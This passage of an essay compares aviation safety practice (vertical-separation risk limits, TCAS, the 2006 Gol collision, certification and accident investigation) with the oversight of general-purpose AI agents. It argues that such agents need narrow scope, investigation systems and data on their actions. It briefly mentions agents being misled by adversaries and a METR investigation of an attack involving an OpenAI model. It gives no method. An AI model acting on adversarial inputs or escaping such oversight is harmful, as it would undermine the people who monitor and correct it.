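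Before allowing closer vertical spacing, ICAO set a limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from collisions caused by lost vertical separation. Boeing counts 78.3 million flight hours for 2025. Even if jets had spent all of them at the heights where the closer spacing applies, the limit would have been about 0.4 accidents for the year. Airlines had to prove that their altimeters were accurate enough. Planners didn't count the protection from TCAS, the last-resort collision-avoidance system, so they couldn't use it to justify the closer spacing.

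Regional agencies have since repeated the assessment and generally found that altimeter errors stay within the limit. In some years, however, mistakes by pilots and controllers have pushed the estimated total risk above it, notably over the North Atlantic. In a typical case, a crew misunderstands an instruction and flies at the wrong level.

More accurate navigation makes a collision more likely when two aircraft are mistakenly at the same altitude on the same route, because it removes the small deviations that would probably have made them miss each other. In September 2006, a business jet and a Gol Boeing 737 collided while flying in opposite directions at 37,000 feet over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the 737. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, so TCAS couldn't warn either crew.

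Over oceans, crews may now deliberately fly one or two nautical miles to the right of their route. If two aircraft on the same route and in the same direction each choose an offset of 0, 1 or 2 miles at random, their paths coincide only a third of the time. In this case, slightly varying the aircraft's paths is safer than making each aircraft navigate more precisely.

### What applies to general-purpose agents

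The aviation record best supports delegating narrow tasks to software. TCAS chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres, and engineers can simulate millions of encounters between two aircraft before they release a new version. A bank's agent that can read emails, write code and move money can take far more actions, and other people may be trying to mislead it. Waymo's cars have a much broader task than TCAS, but the company can still choose which streets they drive on and stop the service in bad conditions. A firm that wants comparable evidence would have to restrict its agent to a similarly well-defined job.

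Certification requires a design to pass an outside review before anyone relies on it. The 737 MAX shows that reviewers can share the designer's mistaken assumptions, especially about how people will act in an emergency. This failure doesn't prove that certification is useless, since the fatal accident rate fell while airlines were flying other certified aircraft. But no regulator certifies general-purpose agents in this way, and a certificate would soon be out of date if the provider changed the model every few months.

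New aircraft designs spread much more slowly than new AI models can. Fourth-generation jets entered service in 1988 and still made only 59% of flights in 2025, so airlines had decades to find faults while most flights used older designs. Firms can put a new AI model into thousands of agents in a day. The same speed lets them correct every copy at once, whereas US airlines had almost ten years after the Air France 447 crash to complete their pilots' stall training. Fast correction helps only if someone finds the fault before it does serious damage and tests the correction properly.

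Finding faults depends on investigation. Under ICAO's rules, investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the BFU, BEA and KNKT all published findings that embarrassed powerful organisations. No equivalent system exists for investigating autonomous agents, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

Even road transport lacks some of the basic data. US companies must report certain crashes involving automated cars but not how many miles the cars drive, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS warns that the current reporting system couldn't monitor a large expansion of automated driving. For agents in banks and data centres, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of actions they take and the authority they have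 for each.
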